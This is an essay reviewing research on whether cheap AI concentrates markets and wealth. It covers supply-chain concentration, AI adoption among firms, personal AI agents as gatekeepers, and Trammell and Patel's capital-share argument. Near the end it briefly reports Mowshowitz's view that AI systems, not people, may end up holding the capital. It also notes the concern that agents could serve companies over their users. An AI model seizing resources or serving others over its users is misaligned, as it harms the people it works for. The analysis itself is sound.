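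Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that some market power is useful because it pays for innovation, which is also the idea behind patents. A developer with the best model earns high profits for a few months, until followers compete those profits away and the developer has to improve again. Goldstein and Salib suggest that today's concentration may be close to ideal, and they would do nothing about it for now.

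This is hard to reconcile with the claim that followers catch up quickly. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model and has six months before an equally good open one appears must earn about $170 million a month above its running costs to recover that cost. If followers needed only two months, it would have to earn $500 million a month. The faster followers catch up, the less profit the developer has to pay for its next model. At present, investors cover the gap. Korinek and Vipra recall that investors in the early digital platforms also accepted years of losses, each hoping to back the winner, until most of the platforms failed and the survivors began to collect monopoly rents.

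An industry can have few firms and still earn little rent. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with $10 trillion in annual revenue and a 1% profit margin. If they split the market equally, its HHI would be 2,500, well into the range regulators call highly concentrated, yet almost all the gain would go to customers or suppliers. The companies would still have a great deal of economic power, because so much of the economy would run on their models.

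### Could a lead become permanent?

A developer can use its best model to help build the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could let the leader keep pulling further ahead. At the extreme, a model that could improve itself without human help might give its owner a monopoly. They noted in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

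A lead of the same length can become more valuable when AI progress speeds up. Suppose a rival stays six months behind the leader, and the length of the tasks a model can complete is a rough measure of its capability. If task length doubles every year, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the rival's. If AI researchers speed up progress until task length doubles every month, the leader's model can handle tasks 64 times as long. Customers might then have little use for the rival's model, even at a very low price.

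For this to happen, further progress must not become harder too quickly. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before, doubling the speed of research makes up for only one such step. Testing new ideas also takes chips, which even a leader with brilliant AI researchers may have to wait for. Rivals can use AI in their research too, including any models the leader has released.

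That last brake fails if the leader keeps its best models to itself. If it uses each model internally for six months before selling it, and open-weight developers match it six months after that, they are a year behind even though the gap appears to be six months. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could also favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. OpenAI set a precedent by offering GPT-4 early to a few companies, including the payments firm Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley.

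A developer that holds a model back earns nothing from customers on it, and a rival may release something similar first. The larger the developer's lead, the longer it can wait, so secrecy is most likely when it would most entrench the leader.

The number of competitive developers has grown while AI has taken over more of the labs' programming, so the feedback loop has not yet shut out competitors. But the OECD's count includes only models on sale, so it would not show a lead that a company had kept in-house.

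### Chips, cloud computing and the supply chain

Goldstein and Salib accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated than the market for models. Akimitsu compares the stages of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) and data as of July 2026. American regulators treat a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score.

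| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
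| Most advanced lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and packaging joins the two. Lithography machines print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, which sell for up to $200 million each. Gallium is a metal used in some chips, and its score measures concentration among countries rather than firms.

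Akimitsu has no full score for AI processors, but one firm supplies about 86% of them, and that share alone would add almost 7,400 points. The OECD reports that in 2023 Nvidia supplied 90% of graphics processors and three companies supplied 74% of cloud computing. The newer shares are lower, but their sources may define the markets differently, so they don't show that concentration has fallen. At an event in December 2025, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, said that three companies controlled two thirds of AI computing power (Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025)).

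The score for models is probably the least reliable in the table, because it uses data from OpenRouter, whose customers are not typical, and measures use rather than spending. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI. Many developers have entered since, but a score based on revenue could still be well above 1,150.

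The risk from a high score also depends on the stage. When an input's price rises, the cost of the finished product rises about in proportion to that input's share of the cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1% to the total. The danger with gallium is that supply stops altogether, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Processors are a large part of the cost of running AI, so their price matters as well as their supply.

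Some of these positions face competition. Google makes its own AI processors, and AMD and Intel are trying to win customers from Nvidia. Entry is slower in other parts of the industry. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, which helps companies that already have electricity for their data centres. Competing also takes a lot of money. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and puts the forecast for 2026 at $660 billion.

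### What a financial bust could do

All these new entrants depend on investors who are willing to lose money for years. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (November 2026) warned that a bust like those that hit the railways could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Suppose five developers each have 20% of a market, which gives an HHI of 2,000. Two belong to companies with large profits from advertising or cloud computing, and three depend on investors' money. If investors stop funding those three and the two rich companies each take over half of their business, the HHI rises to 5,000, even though neither company has built a better model. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that today's large technology companies have enough money to survive short-term losses and wait for long-term gains.

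Large technology companies may not have to buy failing AI companies to get their staff and technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Investors are also linked through shares in the same developers. Amazon and Nvidia both took part in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026, so a crash could hurt a developer, its cloud provider and its chip supplier at the same time.

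American railways went through financial crashes in 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s, according to an interview published by Derek Thompson. Between 1893 and 1897, companies that owned about a third of the country's railway mileage went bankrupt (EBSCO's *Panic of 1893*). Financiers with strong backing, such as J. P. Morgan and Edward Harriman, took over companies and reorganised them.

AI differs from the railways in ways that could make a bust either more or less harmful. Whoever bought a bankrupt railway got track that lasted for decades and that a rival could not cheaply duplicate. AI chips go out of date within years, and nobody can buy up an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could be the useful asset a crash leaves behind.

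The same article is more pessimistic about infrastructure. In past booms, infrastructure owners could not capture enough of the productivity gains to justify their spending, so the benefits spread widely. The companies that own AI data centres may be better able to collect rents from the firms that depend on them, with or without a crash. A crash would at least leave a lot of cheap second-hand chips, which a new developer could buy as easily as Google could if lenders were still willing to fund it.

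## Will cheap AI concentrate the industries that use it?

Far more firms use AI than make it, and cheap AI will affect competition among the users too. It could help the largest retailers and banks widen their lead over smaller rivals, or it could give small firms abilities that only large ones could afford before. American data suggest that AI use was associated with rising concentration until about 2018 and that the link has since faded, though the data cover small firms poorly.

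### Why concentration may rise and then fall

Suppose an AI system for managing stock saves a shop $1 on every item it sells but costs $1 million a year, regardless of sales. A chain that sells 5 million items gains $4 million a year by adopting it, while an independent shop that sells 500,000 would lose $500,000. If the chain has half the market and ten independents have 5% each, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, is 50² + 10 × 5² = 2,750. The chain adopts the system, cuts its prices and raises its share to 60%, which takes the HHI to 3,760. If the system's cost later falls to $200,000 a year, the independents can adopt it too and win customers back.

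*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, builds a model of the US economy around this reasoning. Firms differ in productivity, and only the more productive ones find AI worth its fixed cost. When AI gets cheaper, the large firms that already use it use more of it and gain market share, while some smaller firms start using it and take share back. Concentration rises while few firms can afford AI, then falls once adoption has spread. The same thing happens if the fixed cost of adoption falls instead of the price of AI, and even if firms can improve their AI with their own data, which ought to favour the largest firms.

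In the model, concentration rises until about 15% of firms have adopted AI, then falls. In a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, about 18% of American businesses used it, so the model predicts that concentration will fall as AI spreads further.

The model's version of today's economy has an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak. Survey estimates of how many firms use AI also vary. Firooz and colleagues mention a survey of senior executives in four countries in which about 70% of firms did. That figure doesn't necessarily put the United States far past the peak, because a model fitted to it could peak at a different adoption rate.

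The model also keeps the number of goods-producing firms fixed, so no small firm goes bankrupt while it waits for AI to become affordable. In a real market, the chain might buy the independents or drive them out before the price fell. The model also assumes that new AI developers can enter freely, but a few dominant suppliers could keep prices too high for small firms. The OECD notes that forecasts of large productivity gains assume broad access to affordable AI.

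Firooz and colleagues find that a subsidy of about 3% of AI adopters' revenue would raise welfare the most, by the equivalent of about 0.35% of consumption. Firms with market power produce too little, and the subsidy encourages the most productive of them to produce more. A much larger subsidy would draw in less productive firms and lower average productivity. A tax on AI use would make society worse off. But the model has a single household that owns every firm and pays for the subsidy, so it can't capture any harm from giving public money to large companies and their shareholders.

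### What the American data show

For the early years, Firooz and colleagues build on a 2024 study by Tania Babina and co-authors, who measured AI investment by the share of a firm's workers with AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, large firms were more likely to invest in AI and grew more from it. Industries with more AI investment also became more concentrated.

Firooz and colleagues repeat the exercise with online job advertisements and extend it to 2025. They compare advertisements that mention AI skills with company accounts from Compustat, a database of mostly listed firms. The share of advertisements mentioning AI skills rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 2.56% in 2025. The table shows how much more concentration and markups rose in an industry where this share grew by one standard deviation more than in similar industries.

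| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales share of the largest firm | 8.1 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| HHI | 30% | 0.6% |
| Average markup | 5.3% | 4.2% |

Neither of the later figures for concentration is statistically different from zero. The margin of error for the HHI runs from roughly −7% to +9%, so even the upper end is well below the earlier 30%.

The evidence that AI hiring goes with higher markups comes mainly from 2019–2025, when AI hiring was no longer linked to concentration. The markup link for that period holds whether or not Firooz and colleagues include industries with fewer than five firms. The link for 2010–2018 is only weakly significant, and it disappears when those industries are included.

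These are correlations, and a profitable industry may have more money to spend on AI specialists. Company accounts also miss most small businesses, since few are listed. If independent shops are using AI to take customers from listed chains, these figures will hardly show it, and they will also miss the independents that close.

Job advertisements have become a less reliable measure of AI use. They show that a firm wants people with AI skills, which was a reasonable sign of AI use in 2015, when a company usually needed specialists to build its own prediction software. Today a dentist can subscribe to an AI receptionist without hiring anyone. As the measure misses more users, a real link between AI use and concentration could seem to fade, although that would not explain why the link with markups survived.

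Some advertisements may also have nothing to do with AI. Firooz and colleagues used ChatGPT to suggest keywords for generative AI, and the list includes "Transformers" and "Phi", both names from AI research. But electricity companies also hire people to maintain transformers, and American hospitals use PHI to mean protected health information. Unless the search excluded such cases, it would have counted some electricians and medical clerks as AI staff.

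### How markups can rise while concentration falls

In the model, a large firm's customers are less sensitive to price, so the firm charges a higher markup. With the values that Firooz and colleagues use, a typical firm charges about 16% above cost, and a firm four times as large charges about 24% above cost.

When AI lowers a firm's costs, the firm keeps part of the saving. Suppose a product's cost falls from $10 to $8 and the firm cuts its price from $12 to $10.40. Buyers receive $1.60 of the $2 saving, but the markup rises from 1.2 to 1.3. If small firms adopt AI too, their markups can rise even as they take customers from the market leader.

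| | Leader's share | Leader's markup | Small firms' markup | Average markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader uses AI | 60% | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Everyone uses AI | 50% | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.26 |

Concentration falls in this invented market and the average markup still rises. Buyers may still be paying less than they did before AI.

In the model, this pattern appears when the price of AI falls. If the fixed cost of adoption falls instead, average markups eventually decline, because small firms with low markups gain market share while the price of AI stays the same for large firms. Firooz and colleagues conclude that the falling price of AI has probably been the main cause of its spread so far.

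Another possible explanation is that firms use AI to set prices. Research by Adams and co-authors, which the study cites, found that firms doing this raised their markups, especially the large ones. Accounting could also contribute, because the study measures markups by comparing sales with the cost of goods sold. If a company replaces call-centre staff, whose pay counts towards that cost, with software that it records as overhead, its measured markup rises even if its prices and total costs stay the same.

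### Hayek's knowledge problem

A market can also become more concentrated because central management works better than it used to. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that central management has limits. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could ever have that information, because much of what matters is local, changes quickly or is hard to put into words. A shipping agent knows which lorry is about to leave half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which customer will be upset if the peppermint ice cream runs out. Hayek concluded that the people who know such things should make the decisions.

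Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes central control easier by turning local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy and by letting the headquarters process far more data at once. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Their model starts with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. A manager who owns the café and its ovens has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because some of the reward remains even if the deal with the chain collapses. Central ownership weakens that incentive but makes it easier to coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain without the headquarters. Central ownership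 is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could get a fifth of the value on their own, coordination would have to make their effort worth more than 1.6 times as much. This applies only if the headquarters can acquire the managers' knowledge. If it can't, the model's result matches Hayek's conclusion, and the managers should own the cafés.

The headquarters must also be able to handle the information. With N cafés, of which it can coordinate only K, the condition becomes

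λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés, with α still at a fifth, λ has to exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can coordinate 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it coordinate all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

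However, a firm can centralise its decisions without its industry becoming more concentrated. A city could have 20 cookie chains, each run from its own head office and all competing hard. Retailers also grew for other reasons, such as cheap imports and bulk buying.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggested testing whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. Firooz and colleagues ran regressions that roughly do this, and their result for 2019–2025 doesn't match the theory's prediction. This doesn't refute the theory, because it is about AI that can do all human cognitive work, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that centralisation may not rise steadily before AI reaches that point.

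### When AI favours the branch over the headquarters

The economist Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to write down. In a franchise, the local routines are often already in a manual, while the headquarters has the skill in marketing and managing supplies. If AI makes that skill available to anyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

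Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at developing new ideas as teams without it. He also argues that coordination doesn't require common ownership. Shopify and Amazon's marketplace give small sellers payment and delivery systems while leaving business decisions to them.

In the café model's terms, Goldfarb is saying that AI could raise α, the share of the value that managers can obtain alone. If that share rose from one fifth to four fifths, central ownership would be sure of winning only if coordination made the managers' effort worth 3.4 times as much, rather than 1.6 times. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for knowledge to flow from headquarters to the branches, but they think central control will still win where local decisions depend heavily on one another. AI may therefore centralise airlines further, because moving one plane means rearranging many other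 flights, but help hairdressers stay independent, because one hairdresser's appointments hardly affect another's.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name other conditions that favour local decisions. Some cases are too rare to give AI many examples to learn from, and some customers have unusual tastes. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. In turbulent times, someone who sees a change first may do better by acting at once. The law may also require a licensed pilot or doctor to decide, and people may prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves, but laws and preferences could last as long as voters want them to.

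Goldfarb's argument depends on small firms having access to AI about as good as what large firms use. He thinks that is likely if several developers keep competing and the law allows open models. The OECD warns that selective access to the best models could favour large incumbents, which would undermine his argument.

### Personal agents as a gateway

Goldfarb's example of online marketplaces also shows how an industry can have thousands of small sellers and still depend on one powerful intermediary. Personal AI agents, which can search, book and buy on a user's behalf, could take over that role. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns in its November 2026 report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* that these agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies.

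*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026), an article about the report, notes that all the major AI companies have released consumer agents since the middle of 2026. Colville expects a dominant agent to charge sellers high commissions and to favour those that pay for a better position. Because it would know so much about its users, it could also help sellers charge each of them the most they are willing to pay. Since people also get news through their agents, the company that owns the dominant agent could influence what they learn about politics.

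Suppose 100 shops each have 1% of a market and sell a product at its cost of $80. The HHI is only 100, and no shop has any market power. If every buyer uses the same agent and its owner takes 20% of each sale, the shops must charge $100 to cover their costs. The owner gets $20 per sale, but a study of concentration or markups among the shops would not detect this. If a rival agent took only 5%, the shops could sell through it for about $84.

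Agents could instead weaken today's gatekeepers. An article in Lawfare suggests that agents could help people win back some of the power technology companies have over them. A shopper's agent could compare every seller in seconds and ignore advertisements, which would make it easier for an unknown shop to compete with Amazon. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* says policymakers must ensure that agents either serve their users or disclose when they are serving a company.

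Colville agrees that the danger is smaller when users can easily change agents. But Google, Meta and Microsoft can connect their agents to products that people already use, and Google alone has 29, including Gmail and Android. Someone whose agent has learned their habits and can read all their email may not want to start again with another.

*Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* (Bostoen and Krämer) distinguishes between an agent that shuts out sellers and an operating system that shuts out rival agents. Platforms have already begun to restrict outside agents. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its shop, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shopify let Muse in. By late November Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to the block, with advertising and search as the main issues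 (Herrera 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*).

Google will make outside agents use its own connection system for Gmail, Docs and Calendar from February 2027, and large developers will start paying in April. The price will be $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, according to *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026). An agent that made 200 requests a day for each user would cost its developer $0.60 to $3 per user a month. Google says that its own agents must follow the same rules and that over 99% of developers will pay nothing. The fees look manageable for now, but Google will set them, and it competes with the developers who will pay them. On phones, by contrast, European regulators have ordered Google to give rival AI services access to Android features that its own services use.

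The number of people who switch AI agents each year, and whether they can take their saved preferences with them, would be better evidence of competition between agents than the number on sale, because each agent could have a captive group of users. It would be a bad sign if commissions rose while the cost of running an agent fell, or if contracts stopped shops from charging less through a cheaper agent.

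Researchers could also give several agents the same shopping task and check whether the winning offers were the best value or came from sellers that had paid. Repeating the task with different user profiles would show whether people got different prices for the same product. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, an article on an advisory opinion by the French competition authority, describes a similar exercise that logged which websites AI tools visited and cited.

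The terms of any deal between Amazon and Meta will matter too. If Amazon admits Muse in return for a share of Meta's advertising revenue, a start-up with no advertising business may have nothing to offer for the same access.

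## Would wealth concentrate even if every market were competitive?

If machines did nearly all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners, even if every firm faced strong competition. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that wealth would then keep concentrating for generations.

In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world with advanced AI.

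### Hammers and hands

Capital is everything productive apart from labour, from a barber's scissors to a chip factory. So far capital and labour have been complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. A worker gets little use from a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, each one earns less for its owner. Labour becomes the scarce input, and wages rise. If robots could swing the hammers, capital would be a substitute for labour, and owners could keep adding robots and hammers without running short of workers.

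Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase their capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. In a standard model of a competitive economy, with K for capital and L for labour,

capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where c is a constant. If σ is below 1, accumulation lowers the capital share. If σ is above 1, accumulation raises it. The table starts from a capital share of 40% and shows what happens when owners accumulate more capital per worker and technology stays the same.

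| | Capital share | Wages | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5), 9 times the capital | 7% | 2.4 times | 0.27 times |
| Complements (σ = 0.5), 100 times the capital | 0.7% | 2.7 times | 0.03 times |
| Substitutes (σ = 2), 9 times the capital | 67% | 1.8 times | 5.4 times |
| Substitutes (σ = 2), 100 times the capital | 87% | 4.6 times | 46 times |

When capital and labour are complements, capital owners as a group become poorer by saving more, and workers benefit. This would push down capital's share of income, but the share never collapsed because new technology kept creating uses for more capital. Trammell and Patel put it at 20% to 40% for most of developed countries' history. They also cite a review of 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States.

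Wages rise in every row of the table, even when labour's share falls to 13%, so a falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling pay. But if a robot can do everything a person can, nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to rent the robot, and wages could fall as robots got cheaper.

### When income follows wealth

As capital's share of income approaches 1, the distribution of income comes to match the distribution of wealth, which is much more unequal. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

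But people own different assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help make chips or robots. The land under it may not be valuable in an automated economy either, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

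Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and their ownership is more concentrated. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel estimate a Gini coefficient of well over 0.9 for public stocks. Ownership of private firms, including many AI start-ups, is usually even more concentrated.

### How the gap compounds

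If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, inequality would settle at a high level. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising instead, because the rich tend to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns.

Suppose two families both earn 5% a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything and the other spends two fifths of its income, so their fortunes grow at 5% and 3%. The ratio of their fortunes grows by a factor of 1.05/1.03 each year, so it doubles about every 36 years. If the first family starts out 100 times as rich, it is almost 700 times as rich after a century. The same thing happens if both families reinvest everything but one earns 5% and the other 3%.

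Large investors can earn more partly because they can buy into fast-growing companies before those companies go public. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A growing part of a firm's value comes from technology that it wants to keep secret, and small investors can't afford to investigate what that technology is worth.

This trend may not last. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that private companies still made up well under 20% of the market, excluding tiny firms, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. AI could also make the paperwork for listing cheaper. Trammell thought buying a share of the whole economy would probably get easier. That would narrow the difference in returns but not in saving.

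Fewer people also build new fortunes in an automated economy. Today a founder with little money can become very rich, which reduces the share of wealth that belongs to old families. If the entrepreneurs are AI systems, the profits go to their owners. Heirs who spend their inheritance can't earn it back through work. Poor countries face a similar problem, since they have mostly caught up by importing equipment and making their workers more productive.

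### What competition policy can reach

Suppose a family owns $100 million worth of robots, and investors can earn 5% a year elsewhere. In a competitive market the robots bring in $5 million a year after wear and tear, which is an ordinary return to capital. If the family's firm has a monopoly and makes $12 million instead, the extra $7 million is monopoly profit.

A competition authority could eliminate the $7 million by letting rivals in, but it would have no reason to eliminate the $5 million, because investors would not supply robots for less. If the family reinvests that $5 million, its fortune still doubles about every 14 years. Even antitrust that works perfectly can therefore leave in place the process that Trammell and Patel describe.

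Competition still affects who starts out rich and who can invest in AI. In the June interview, the economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, compared AI with electricity, whose benefits went mostly to users. If open models stay six to nine months behind the best ones, most large companies will have good AI, and anyone with an index fund will own part of the gains, but most savers will miss out if a few private developers keep them. Trammell pointed out, however, that a company could be far ahead of its rivals and still have millions of shareholders.

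### Will people still pay for human work?

Some objections rest on the claim that automation will be incomplete. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% do now. Machines replaced the farm workers, food became cheap, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody had foreseen. Thompson expects this to continue because people want things from other people, including art, podcasts and companionship.

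Imas has some experimental evidence for this. People bidding real money for an art print valued a unique one much more when they believed a person had made it than when they believed AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, their bids fell a lot for the human-made print but did not change for the AI print. Imas thinks the preference could extend to ordinary jobs. Patients might pay more for a doctor who gives them the diagnosis in person, even if they let AI handle everything else. He says economists lack the data to tell how many jobs are like this.

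Trammell and Patel answer that their argument allows for some jobs to remain, but requires each human service to have a machine-made alternative close enough that people don't shift most of their spending to the human version as the alternative gets cheaper. In June Trammell went further and called the effect of full automation on capital's share of income ambiguous. If people soon had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they might spend most of their money on human performers such as ballerinas, which would raise labour's share.

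He still expects it to fall. A Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that once horses, yurts and yogurt were plentiful, people would spend everything on singers. But people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Computing is a counterexample, because its share of the economy fell even as the number of transistors grew enormously. But Patel noted in the interview that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were much better. Better models had made the H100's computing time more valuable.

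Thompson's argument is also about consumption, but the rich invest much of their income. If owners put 70% of national income into machines built entirely by other machines, workers could earn at most the remaining 30%, even if people spent all of it on human work.

The economist Brian Albrecht makes a more limited objection in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, perhaps to 60% or 70%, but argues that it can reach 100% only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital grows without limit. This is a good reason to doubt that the share will reach 100%, but even 70% would be far above the historical range, and income inequality could rise a great deal without wages ever becoming negligible.

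### What if machines can do everything?

Albrecht's other objections apply even if machines can easily replace people. Investors add machines only while the next one will earn enough to cover its loss of value and give them a return for waiting. Fast progress makes AI equipment more useful, but it also makes last year's equipment obsolete. If a chip loses 30% of its value in a year and investors want a 3% return, it has to earn 33% of its price that year.

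In the substitutes example above, suppose capital is initially worth three years of output. It then earns about 13% a year before depreciation, and the return falls towards 5% as capital accumulates. If investors need 8% to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting, they stop adding to capital when it reaches nine times its original level, with a capital share of 67%. If they need 33%, they would not even maintain the original stock. For capital to grow without limit in that case, AI would have to make it more than six times as productive.

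Trammell and Patel accept the 30% figure for AI chips and acknowledge that their argument holds only if capital can grow on its own. They expect very high returns, and a robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year would easily earn more than 33%. Land or energy could still run short later, but even then ownership could continue to concentrate, because patient families could keep buying assets from impatient ones.

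Albrecht also thinks workers would bear much of the cost of the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel propose. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means machines must earn 10% before tax. Investors then build fewer machines, so workers have less equipment and earn lower wages. Making the tax worldwide doesn't prevent this, because savers can still spend their money instead of investing it.

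Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, but they think limiting inequality is worth the slower growth. They and Albrecht are partly judging the tax by different standards, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Dos Capital*. A tax can lower wages and still narrow the gap between rich and poor if the government gives the revenue to people who own little. The wage loss also matters less as the economy approaches full automation, because wages become a small part of most people's income.

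Another objection is that property law would change if AI could do everything. Thompson finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI still under human control and the property rules of 2025, and expects ideas about ownership to change as abundance arrives. But if they change because voters demand a share, the change would limit inequality through redistribution, which is roughly what Trammell and Patel recommend.

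Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but lists several premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. People must survive, keep most of the capital, and manage it sensibly even when AI can outthink them, and governments must respect their claims indefinitely. He thinks AI systems are more likely to end up with the capital. Trammell and Patel present their essay as a study of what follows if Piketty's model comes to apply, and they do little to defend these premises. If Mowshowitz is right, the public is in more danger than Trammell and Patel suggest, because even today's rich would lose their wealth.

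### The American labour share in 2026

The latest American figures seem at first to support Trammell and Patel. The labour share in businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A year earlier it was 53.8%, as Fortune (2026) reported at the time. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits also fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income. That puts 2026 on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

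But most of the decline in the labour share came before generative AI. It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s, according to S&P Global (2026), and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020. Other explanations for the long decline include weaker unions, globalisation and the growth of very large, profitable firms. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that the fall since the pandemic resembled those around earlier recessions. Almost all of the recent fall happened within industries, rather than through shifts towards industries that use less labour.

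Labor's share also falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay, whatever the reason, as the economist Jared Bernstein explains in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. Over the latest four quarters, productivity rose by 2.4% and real hourly pay by 0.7%, a difference that alone would lower a share of 53.8% by about 0.9 percentage points. The share reached a record low even though real pay rose slightly.

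Tariffs complicate the comparison because they can lower the measured labour share without any gain to owners. If a business pays $55 to workers and $45 to owners, and a new import tax adds $2 to the measured value of its output, the labour share falls from 55% to 53.9%. The economist Joel Prakken removed such taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) and found no decline in the labour share since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. His data stop in the first quarter of 2026, so they miss the falls in the next two quarters.

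Those two quarters may not be the start of a trend. The FRED database's *Business Sector* series (2026), which includes farms, shows the labour share rising at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, then falling at a rate of 4.9% in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau also revises the underlying numbers. It first put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6% and raised that to 4.9% a month later.

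Even a lasting decline in the labour share would not show who was gaining, or why. Non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the latest four quarters, and Fortune reported in September that profit margins were breaking records. Part of the money that workers no longer receive may therefore be monopoly profit, which competition policy could reduce. Some of it may replace worn-out equipment. If companies own $100 billion worth of chips that lose 30% of their value each year, $30 billion of their income only replaces that lost value, but it still lowers the measured labour share.

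If Trammell and Patel's mechanism were operating, capital would be replacing workers without becoming less valuable. Returns after depreciation would stay high while capital per worker grew quickly, and estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, would rise above 1. The labour share would also fall in industries where AI does much of the work and firms still compete hard on price.

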